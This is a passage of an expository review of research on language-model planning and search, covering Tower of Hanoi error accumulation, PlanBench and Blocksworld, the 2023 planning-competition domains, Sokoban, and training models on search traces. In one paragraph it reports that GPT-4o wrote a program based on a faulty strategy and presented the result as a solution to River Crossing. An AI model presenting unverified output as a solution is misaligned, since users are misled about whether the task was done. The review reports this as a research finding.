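The chance of an error on each move seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, as it did in Ramezanali and colleagues' mazes, so a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes an error about once every 100 moves with 10 disks, the same rate would let it solve 73% of 5-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with 10.

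In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues addressed a related objection, that the failures come from the random choice of tokens. When they had R1 always write the most likely token, it failed completely at 8 disks, one disk sooner than with random choice. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not accumulated errors, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested accumulated errors more directly. They kept the puzzle at 10 disks and asked for only the first c moves, so they could lengthen the task without adding disks. They also numbered the disks in random order, so a memorized solution would not work. The prompt gave a rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the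 third-smallest disk moves.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all failed as c grew, although the rule left them nothing to search for. Raju and Netrapalli explain the shape of the decline as follows. The model's attention to earlier text is slightly inaccurate, and the errors add up over a long task. The typical size of the total error grows in proportion to c. The answer stays correct until the error crosses a threshold, at which point the model writes a wrong token. If the error has q independent parts, each following a normal distribution, their formula for accuracy is equivalent to

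a = P(χ²_q < q / (r c²))

where r measures the noise per token and χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q standard normal random numbers. When q is 2, this simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)). A model that gets 50 moves right 98% of the time would then get 100 right 63% of the time and 200 right 22% of the time. At a constant step accuracy, it would still succeed 93% of the time at 200 moves. The formula therefore allows near-perfect results on short tasks and a steep fall on longer ones, with no special breakdown at any particular size.

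The curve fits most of the eight tasks that Raju and Netrapalli tried, including reversing lists and multiplying numbers. It fails completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. Even a good fit doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause, since the curve has two adjustable numbers. When prompted to write numbers as polynomials, which labels every digit with its place, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. This supports the noisy-attention explanation, because the labels should make it easier to attend to the right digit.

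Both teams found that models fail at the Tower of Hanoi even when given the method. Shojaee and colleagues call this a limit on the models' ability to follow logical steps, while Raju and Netrapalli say it isn't a failure of reasoning. Much of this disagreement is about whether "reasoning" includes carrying out a known procedure without mistakes. Neither result shows that the models can't work out what to do.

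### Asking for a program instead

A model can also demonstrate a correct solution method without listing every move. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable figure.

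This shows that the models have learned the procedure, as expected for such a famous puzzle, but not that they can follow it for 255 moves or find one for an unfamiliar puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues similarly note that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data.

Khan and colleagues let models run programs. With Python, both GPT-4o and o4-mini solved River Crossing with up to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searches systematically through the possible crossings. With 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, such a search was no longer practical. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty strategy and presented the result as a solution. o4-mini also started with a faulty strategy, but it simulated the plan, found that it failed, and switched to one that worked. This is search backtracking at the level of whole strategies, in which the model uses the program's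 output to decide when to give one up. The evidence comes from a handful of conversations, so it shows that o4-mini can do this but not how often it does.

Khan and colleagues conclude that Apple's results reflect the lack of tools rather than a limit on reasoning. Apple replies that it left tools out on purpose, to test whether the models themselves could explore and follow steps. It compares this to a maths exam that bans software to test what students understand. Both sides have a point, but they are addressing different questions. Letting the model use a program makes sense for someone who just needs a solution. Apple's results matter more for problems that nobody has stated precisely enough for a program to solve.

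### How later models do on the puzzles

Newer models solve harder puzzles but still don't pass every level. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. The models had to write complete solutions, which a program checked. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Average success fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty.

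No model did best on every puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro, which failed there, lasted longest in Checker Jumping, where several models failed at the second level and all had failed by the highest levels. In River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable as the puzzles grew, while the other four often failed from the second level on. So by late 2025, some models could reliably solve the puzzle on which the models Apple tested had failed after about four moves.

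These results are hard to compare with Apple's. Utsho and colleagues describe difficulty by level rather than by number of disks or pairs, and they seem to record a single outcome for each model at each level. Apple used "collapse" for accuracy close to zero, but Utsho and colleagues use it to mean that a model gave no complete or readable answer. Their checking program for Checker Jumping also accepts a jump over a checker of the same colour, which the rules forbid.

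All six models date from 2025. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, solved nearly all of the image mazes described earlier, so current models can probably handle larger puzzles than these six could. The maze result doesn't show how many disks or pairs they would manage.

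## Can the newest models match dedicated planning programs?

In 2023, the best language models failed most planning problems with five blocks or fewer. By early 2026, one model solved slightly more problems than the winners of the latest international planning competition on a set of 360, some with hundreds of blocks. Its results varied widely by type of problem. The models do best where they can repeat a simple routine, while planning programs still do better at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

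### Why researchers concluded that models can't plan

Much of the early evidence comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University. Its most widely used part has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. A robot hand moves one block at a time, and picking a block up and putting it down count as separate steps. Each problem's shortest plan has between 2 and 16 steps. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a preliminary human score of 70% for finding the shortest plan on such problems.

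GPT-4 solved about 35% of the 600 Blocksworld problems. It did far worse on Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions and relations in the same problems with unrelated words but keeps the rules unchanged. It solved one of the 600 renamed problems without a solved example in the prompt, and 26 with one. A classical planner does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules.

Unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't fully explain this. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems even when it was given a translation of the disguised names into the ordinary ones. A later version of the 2023 paper reports that further training on Blocksworld also had little effect.

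The Arizona group concluded that language models do "approximate retrieval", meaning they produce something similar to plans they have seen instead of working one out. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that models can't plan on their own but can help by proposing plans for other programs to check. This was a reasonable reading of the results at the time, and it implied that models would keep failing on planning problems with meaningless names.

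### Gains and limits with o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week and published a fuller study the following month, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). They added a third version of the problems in which every name was a random string, in case the words in Mystery Blocksworld were in the training data. The table shows success rates for prompts without a solved example.

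| Model or program | Ordinary names | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Earlier models had scored zero with random strings, so o1's 37.3% was hard to explain as retrieval. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted this and called o1 an approximate reasoner, though still far from reliable.

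Plan length was one reason for their caution. On 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, even with ordinary names. Most of the problems it solved required fewer than 28 steps. This decline is too steep to explain by constant accuracy per step. At that constant accuracy, its 97.8% success rate on the 600 small problems would imply at least 64% at 40 steps, even if every small problem had taken only two steps. A limit on reasoning may have been part of the cause, because the number of reasoning tokens stopped rising as the problems got longer.

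Results also varied by type of problem. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview on about ten problems in each of six domains. The model solved all the problems in Blocksworld and tyre changing, and nine of ten about robots carrying balls. It solved none about mixing cocktails, painting floor tiles or building structures. On the cocktail and building problems, every failed plan broke a rule. Seven of the ten floor-painting failures instead occurred because the model could not put together a plan that reached the goal. GPT-4 had mostly failed in that domain by breaking the rules, so o1-preview apparently followed them well enough that finding a plan became the main difficulty.

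### A test with 360 new problems

Corrêa and colleagues released their comparison in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. The problems are much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and up to 78 boxes in Sokoban.

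Each model got one attempt per problem and no tools. The prompt contained the rules and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. VAL, a standard plan checker, ran each plan and accepted any that reached the goal. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each problem. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204 problems, and the two competition winners, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, solved 227 and 234.

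The researchers also replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again. The table compares Scorpion Maidu with two models under both conditions. Changing the names does not affect the planners.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
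| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total (360)** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

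GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, so the improvement across generations is very large. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners is much less certain, because it is only 11 problems and the model attempted each problem once. Gemini solved four more Transport problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones, probably by chance, which suggests how much the scores can vary. The three planners also have different strengths, so running all of them would solve at least 253 problems.

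### Where a routine is enough

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes from two domains, Spanner and Childsnack. It solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in those two combined, but 25 fewer in the other six.

In Spanner, a worker collects spanners on the way to a gate and has to tighten the nuts there. The paths run in one direction and each spanner works only once, so a worker who arrives with too few can't go back for more. A search program can reach this dead end if its estimate of the remaining work doesn't account for it, which probably explains why LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 problems. A worker who picks up every spanner along the way never gets stuck like this. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved all 45.

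Childsnack has a similar shortcut. Some children have allergies, and a planner that uses up the safe ingredients on the others gets stuck. Making the allergic children's sandwiches first avoids the problem.

A routine can also produce very long plans without any difficult choices. GPT-5 produced the longest valid plan in the study, with 1,729 steps, in Miconic, where a lift takes up to 470 passengers to their floors. The lift can carry each passenger separately in at most four actions: go to the passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination and let them out. Repeating this for 470 passengers takes at most 1,880 steps.

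GPT-5's plan had at least 20% more steps than LAMA's plan for the same problem, since LAMA solved every Miconic problem and its longest plan had 1,438 steps. GPT-5's plan is strong evidence that it can keep track of a long sequence of actions, but little evidence about its ability to search. In Blocksworld, Gemini's visible reasoning often used the simple method of unstacking every block first.

Having a routine doesn't guarantee success. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine of the 45 Miconic problems, probably because they were long, while all three planners solved every one. The models did worst relative to the planners in Rovers, where several vehicles must collect samples, take pictures and send back data. LAMA solved 34 of these problems and Gemini solved 16. Rovers plans can exceed a thousand steps and involve many goals at once, so we can't tell from the table alone whether the models failed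 to find a plan or found one but wrote it out incorrectly.

### Recognising a disguised problem

The results with random names are the best evidence against the retrieval argument. When random names replaced the ordinary ones, the number of problems Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell only from 245 to 231. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, and GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to zero.

But a model may still recognise a disguised domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their rules. For example, it could identify a grid with objects to push as Sokoban, then use anything it had learned about Sokoban in training. It never identified the other four domains.

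Recognising a domain doesn't seem to explain Gemini's success, since it lost seven problems in total across the four domains it recognised and seven across the four it didn't. A model might still recognise a problem without writing that it has, and a routine such as collecting everything on the way is simple enough to rediscover. Either way, the model has to apply what it knows to unfamiliar names, which GPT-4 could barely do even when given a translation.

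Not all recent models do well on problems with disguised names. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% of PlanBench's 600 disguised Blocksworld problems, while GPT-5.2 solved only 6.2%. o1-preview scored 52.8% in 2024, so GPT-5.2's low score may reflect how much reasoning the testers allowed rather than its ability.

### Why Sokoban is the better test of search

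In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner that isn't a goal is stuck for good, because the player can't pull it and would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas a wrong move in Blocksworld can be undone in a few extra steps. So the player has to do any backtracking mentally, before pushing.

A problem can have dead ends without requiring this kind of search, as Spanner does, but no simple rule avoids all the dead ends in Sokoban. A computer can quickly decide whether a Blocksworld problem has a solution, whereas Sokoban is PSPACE-complete (Valmeekam et al.; Monti et al.), which means that every known general method can take exponentially long as puzzles grow. Some Sokoban puzzles are still easy, such as the straight corridors in SokoBench.

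In 2024, o1-preview solved 7 of 55 small Sokoban puzzles, and Llama 3.1 405B solved none. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of 45 Sokoban puzzles, many of them far larger. The dedicated planning programs solved between 17 and 22, so the puzzles were hard for them too. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 more problems than GPT-5 across the whole test, but the same number in Sokoban.

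*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 225 new Sokoban puzzles with one to three boxes, on boards from 6 × 6 to 10 × 10. The reference solutions had between 2 and 67 moves, with a median of 19. When the models read the board as text and wrote the whole plan at once, GPT-6.1 solved 66.2% of the puzzles and Gemini solved 80.0%. This is a large improvement in two years over o1-preview, which was tested on different puzzles of similar size. GPT-6.1 still did worse with more boxes, solving 77.3% of the puzzles with one box and 53.3% of those with three.

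The researchers tested the parts of the task separately. Both models predicted the outcome of a single move almost perfectly (98.2% and 100%). Given a sequence of 5 to 20 moves, GPT-6.1 reported the player's final position correctly 86.7% of the time and Gemini 99.2%. Losing track of the board may therefore explain some of GPT-6.1's failures, but hardly any of Gemini's.

Zhang and colleagues then removed most of the need to track the board by showing it to the models again after every one to three moves. The models still failed 13% to 19% of the puzzles, depending on the model and on whether the board was text or an image. Of 140 failed attempts, 131 ended with a push that made the puzzle unsolvable. Under the same conditions, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 84% to 87% of the Sokoban puzzles and 100% of the mazes, where the player can undo every move. The maze routes were also shorter, at most 17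 moves, so irreversibility may not fully explain the difference.

The most likely explanation is that the models don't look far enough ahead before some pushes. Zhang and colleagues reach this explanation by elimination, but they tested the two models' single moves and tracking only on the smaller boards. The figure of 131 may also include failures caused by misreading the board, because the software stopped an attempt as soon as a puzzle became unsolvable. But both models handled single moves well, so misreading is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

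### Checking a step and judging a position

To avoid a bad push, a model has to judge whether the goal will still be reachable afterwards. This may be a different ability from applying the rules. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some concerned a single step, such as which actions are possible now, while others concerned the whole problem, such as whether an action can ever become possible. Some also asked for *landmarks*, facts that must become true at some point in every valid plan, such as holding the key in the four-room problem.

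The researchers tested whether a single planning ability could explain which questions each model got right. A formula with two abilities fitted better:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

P is the chance of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the difficulty of the question for each ability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns each difference between ability and difficulty into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies these two numbers, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the numbers are 0.95 and 0.2, the chance of success is 19%, and raising the first to 0.99 increases it only to about 20%.

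Questions about single steps depended mainly on the first ability, and questions about reachability and landmarks mainly on the second. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly changed the second. Having models keep files of visited states, dead ends and options still open did not improve overall accuracy over ordinary reasoning for seven of the eight models that could use the files properly.

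The results fit the Sokoban failures, where models apply the rules correctly but misjudge a position. But the results come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may have improved at both applying rules and judging positions.

### Shortest plans, impossible goals and cost

Corrêa and colleagues accepted plans of any length, but say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. In its Blocksworld problems, Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for building towers of more than 100 chosen blocks, while LAMA had trouble at about 25. A*, a search method that guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the problems within 60 seconds, whereas the planners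 in Corrêa and colleagues' test had 30 minutes.

The design of the problems explains much of this result. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, put each chosen block in a separate tower and left the bottom block of the new tower in place. The length of the shortest plan is then

C = 2 × (number of blocks on top of the chosen ones) + 2 × (number of chosen blocks − 1)

If three chosen blocks have four, two and no blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions. Clearing away everything above the chosen blocks and then stacking them in order always gives a shortest plan, so the model doesn't have to compare alternative plans, which is the hard part of finding a shortest plan in general.

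When Bohnet and colleagues put two chosen blocks in each tower, this routine no longer worked as well. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The 21% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful plans in the simpler version were always optimal.

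Classical planners also offer guarantees that a language model doesn't, and some can prove that a goal is impossible. A checking program can reject a language model's invalid plans, but if the model finds no valid plan, the user can't tell whether one exists. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocksworld problems, and it recognised 27. For another 54, it wrote a complete plan that could not work. It also declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible when they used random names. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found in October 2026 that four models recognised impossible goals in fewer than 10% of attempts, but the four included older models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

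The models also cost far more to run. In 2024, running o1-preview on 100 problems cost about $42, while Fast Downward took about a tenth of a second per problem on a personal computer. The planners in Corrêa and colleagues' study ran on a single processor core and usually finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the 360 problems, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. For a problem already written in PDDL, a planner is usually the cheaper choice. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models PDDL too, so their study did not test the models' main practical advantage, the ability to accept problems in ordinary English.

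## Do models search and backtrack when they reason, and can they be trained to?

Language models do try options, reject them and go back when they reason, but they also repeat failed attempts and leave some options untried. A planning program searches by a fixed procedure and keeps an exact record of what it has tried, while a model without tools has to keep that record in its own reasoning. Training can make models backtrack more often and solve more problems, sometimes more than the program they learned from.

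### Depth-first search on a small tree

Many studies of search use Countdown, a version of the game of 24 in which the target varies. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, give an example with the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22 and the target 16. *Depth-first search* follows one choice as far as it leads, then returns to the most recent point that still has an untried choice:

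1. It starts with 96 − 78 = 18, which leaves 11, 22 and 18.
2. It tries 22 − 11 = 11, which leaves 18 and 11. These make 7 or 29, so it goes back to 11, 22 and 18.
3. It tries 18 − 11 = 7, which leaves 22 and 7. These make 15 or 29, so it goes back again.
4. It tries 22 / 11 = 2, which leaves 18 and 2. Since 18 − 2 = 16, it has reached the target.

The program ignores results such as 18 × 11, which are too far from the target.

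A searcher has to keep a record of its current path and the choices it has already tried at each point on that path, and it needs a test for dead ends. If it loses the path, it goes back to the wrong place. If it loses the record of earlier choices, it repeats some branches and skips others. A faulty test for dead ends can make it abandon the branch that contains the solution.

With b choices at each of d steps, there are b^d complete paths, and in the worst case a search must try them all to find the solution. Two choices at each step make 1,024 paths after 10 steps and about a million after 20. Four choices make about a million after 10 steps and over a trillion after 20. Countdown with four numbers has 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 paths, or 3,888 if both orders of subtraction and division count, as in the earlier figure for the game of 24. A fifth number raises the total from 1,152 to 46,080.

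Depth-first search needs little memory because a program can forget a branch once it has ruled it out. But a model that writes out its search has to find its place in an ever longer record. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that a written search with five numbers can take 60,000 tokens.

### Wandering instead of searching

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, compared the reasoning of six models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a systematic search. They define a search as systematic if every step follows the rules, it reaches a goal, and every state it visits helps to find a goal or rule out an alternative. They used eight tasks, including the game of 24, and had the models write their reasoning in a fixed format so software could check each step. The table lists some of the failures they describe.

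| Failure | Example | What the searcher lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid step | Using the same number twice in the game of 24 | A correct record of what is allowed |
| Wrong return | Going back to the wrong decision while listing the possible orders of some items | The current path |
| Missed branch | Stopping before listing every order | A record of what is still untried |
| Repeated attempt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet working out several times that 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 | A record of what it has tried |
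| Endless loop | QwQ-32B switching between the same two attempts until it runs out of tokens | A way to recognise that it is stuck |

The paper illustrates these failures but doesn't report how often each occurs. Its main measurement comes from asking models to list every distinct order of a set of items, a few of which may be identical. All six models found a smaller share of the orders as the number of orders grew, and the smaller models declined sooner. Some of this decline may come from the length of the answer rather than poor search, since a complete answer has to list every order. Eight different items have 40,320 orders, and three of the models could write only 32,768 tokens.

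Lu and colleagues also calculate how omissions affect a search. They consider a tree with two choices at each point, a depth of d and m solutions. The searcher has unlimited time, but sometimes leaves out a branch by mistake. If q is its chance of not doing so at each point, its chance of finding a solution is

P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

The table shows the results for q = 95%.

| Depth of the tree | One solution | Ten solutions |
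|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 38% | 99% |
| 40 | 14% | 77% |
| 80 | 2% | 16% |

When a problem has one solution, success falls exponentially with depth, as it does when a model makes errors in carrying out a plan. With ten solutions, a careless searcher looks almost perfect up to a depth of 20 and then gets much worse. A test of short problems with many solutions can therefore hide poor search. The formula simplifies by treating the solutions as independent. In a real tree, skipping a branch near the start loses every solution on it.

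### Going round in circles

The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a 3 × 3 board. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order, which takes at most 31 moves if the player makes no mistakes. There are always at least two possible moves, so 31 moves allow more than two billion sequences, but these lead to only 181,440 different boards. A searcher can therefore explore far fewer than b^d boards if it remembers the ones it has seen. Otherwise, it may keep returning to the same boards.

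Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 of these puzzles to four models without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 22% after seeing three worked examples and 30% when the examples followed a simple search procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved just one puzzle under all three prompts they tried, mostly because it made illegal moves.

The researchers then gave the models up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, starting from the last legal position. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% when they also told it what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. Its solutions averaged 49 moves, compared with 21 for the shortest possible solutions, and used about 75,000 tokens each.

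Finally, the models chose one move at a time. Software showed them the board, the legal moves and their previous move, then carried out the move they picked. No model solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, which counted as a failure. GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit. It made about 47 legal moves on average, but these brought the tiles a total of only about six squares closer to their places.

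Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when software keeps track of the board for them. But the models could see their last move but not the earlier boards, so they lacked the record of past attempts that a search needs. The rule against repeated boards also prevented them from undoing moves to recover from a mistake. Neither restriction would have hurt a model that worked out a complete solution before each move. GPT-5-Thinking could do this for some puzzles when it had to write the whole plan, so it may have reasoned less carefully when it had to give only one move.

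### Choosing the best-looking next step

A model that picks one move at a time can also fail because a move that looks good leads to a bad position. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning generally works this way. They treat it as a *greedy* method, which scores each possible next action and takes the highest-scoring one. If the score doesn't reflect what happens later, an early mistake can ruin the whole plan.

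They prove three results about this kind of method:

- Suppose the score favours action a over action b. For any plan of two or more steps and any reward M, there is a problem in which the greedy method earns nothing and the best plan earns at least M. To construct one, put a dead end behind a and the reward behind b.
- Beam search, which keeps the B highest-scoring partial plans instead of one, can fail just as badly. If there are more than B possible first actions and the reward lies behind the one with the lowest score, the search discards it immediately.
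- In some problems, every method that uses only these scores earns nothing, while a method that simulates the consequences one step ahead finds the best plan.

These proofs concern the worst case. The same kind of construction also defeats any method with a fixed lookahead, since the reward can lie one step beyond it. More importantly, written reasoning probably isn't greedy in this sense, because a reasoning model can write out several possible continuations and compare them before it acts. The proofs apply to agents that score only the next step, so they don't show that reasoning models can't plan.

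To test the argument, Wang and colleagues used questions that require following links through a graph of facts. For example, finding the currency of the country where a singer was born means going from the singer to the birthplace, then to the country and its currency. Every graph contained a path to the answer. They also identified traps, which are first steps that look best but lead away from the answer. The methods they compared did about equally well when the researchers forced the first step to be correct, but all of them failed when it was forced to be a trap.

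Their own method, FLARE, searches ahead before each action:

1. A language model proposes a limited number of possible actions.
2. The software simulates where they lead, usually three steps ahead.
3. A language model compares the simulated paths and rates them.
4. The software uses these ratings to update the value of the actions that led to each path.
5. After many simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest value and starts again from the new state.

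To decide which action to simulate next, FLARE picks the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) )

Q(s, a) is the current value of action a in state s. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a there. The second term is larger for actions the search has rarely tried, and c sets the weight of that term. The search can therefore try an action again even if it looked bad at first, which a purely greedy method would never do.

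| Method | Fell for a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error | Accuracy on the hardest question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The accuracy figures are averages over two agent designs and four models, the largest of which was GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o working one step at a time in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 percentage points in the other. Looking ahead clearly helped these older models. But even with FLARE, they recovered from fewer than a third of their first errors, and some of the remaining failures were loops.

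The results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, give less support to the idea that models need a separate planning method. An agent without lookahead completed 61.3% of the tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. Training seems to have achieved almost as much, since a model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4% without an outside program to run the search.

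### Training on searches that contain mistakes

Most text shows the solution to a problem and leaves out the failed attempts. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that this is why language models are bad at searching. For *Stream of Search*, they wrote programs that solved Countdown problems with 12 kinds of search and recorded everything the programs tried, including dead ends. They then trained a small model (250 million parameters) to produce such records.

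The programs discarded branches that looked unpromising, so only about 57% of the 500,000 records ended in a solution. A second model of the same size learned from 500,000 correct solutions that included no search steps. Although the model trained on searches had seen far fewer correct answers, it solved 51.3% of new problems, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on solutions.

The model trained on searches visited states that didn't closely match those of any single search method, so it was not simply copying one of the programs. When Gandhi and colleagues trained it further on its own successful attempts or by reinforcement learning, it solved 5 or 6 percentage points more of the new problems. It also solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original search had failed, and about 4% of those that none of the 12 methods could solve.

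Later work tried to make the training examples more useful. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes inserting the next step of a known solution into a model's own failed search. The model then continues from there, so it learns to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes and reach a correct answer.

### Why reinforcement learning helps some models more

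Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but by the end Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

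The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already showed all four, while Llama showed them much less. To test whether this caused Qwen's greater improvement, the researchers first trained Llama on a few kinds of worked examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After training on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning.

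In two further tests, examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with correct ones, as long as they showed the same habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless text did not help, and Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. Llama therefore seems to have benefited from learning how to search, rather than from seeing correct answers or having more room to write. The experiments used small models and a single game, so they don't show that backtracking matters as much for large models or other problems.

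### One long search or many short attempts

A model that backtracks writes much longer answers than one that goes straight for a solution, so the direct model can make many separate attempts with the same amount of computing. Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches on Countdown and Sudoku by training small models from scratch, some on complete depth-first searches and others only on the correct solutions. They counted the direct model as successful if any of its attempts was correct, which is fair for these games because a program can easily check an answer.

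The direct model did better on Countdown, while the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. These results are consistent with those of *Stream of Search*, where the direct model had only one short attempt at each problem.

Qin and colleagues think the depth of the search explains the difference. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three steps, so a direct model can often guess the whole solution in a few attempts. The Sudoku puzzles had 50 to 60 empty squares, and a single wrong digit spoils an attempt. The researchers tested this explanation by joining two Countdown problems together to make the search deeper. The direct model's lead shrank, and in some cases the backtracking model overtook it. They also made the Sudoku search shallower by filling in ten more squares of each puzzle. The backtracking model's lead shrank, although the result was clear only for the larger of two model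 sizes.

Part of the problem on Countdown was the quality of the searches in the training data. The backtracking model made many of the same mistakes as the program it had learned from, and making the model larger didn't help. It also wrote out steps it could have done without writing them down. When the researchers removed the last step of each search path from the training examples, the model solved 124 of 200 test problems, up from 102 and about as many as the direct model.

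After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown problems, while the program it had learned from solved only 57%. The direct model's success rate on its first attempt rose sharply, to just over 40%, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them no longer helped much.

### Learning to leave a dead end

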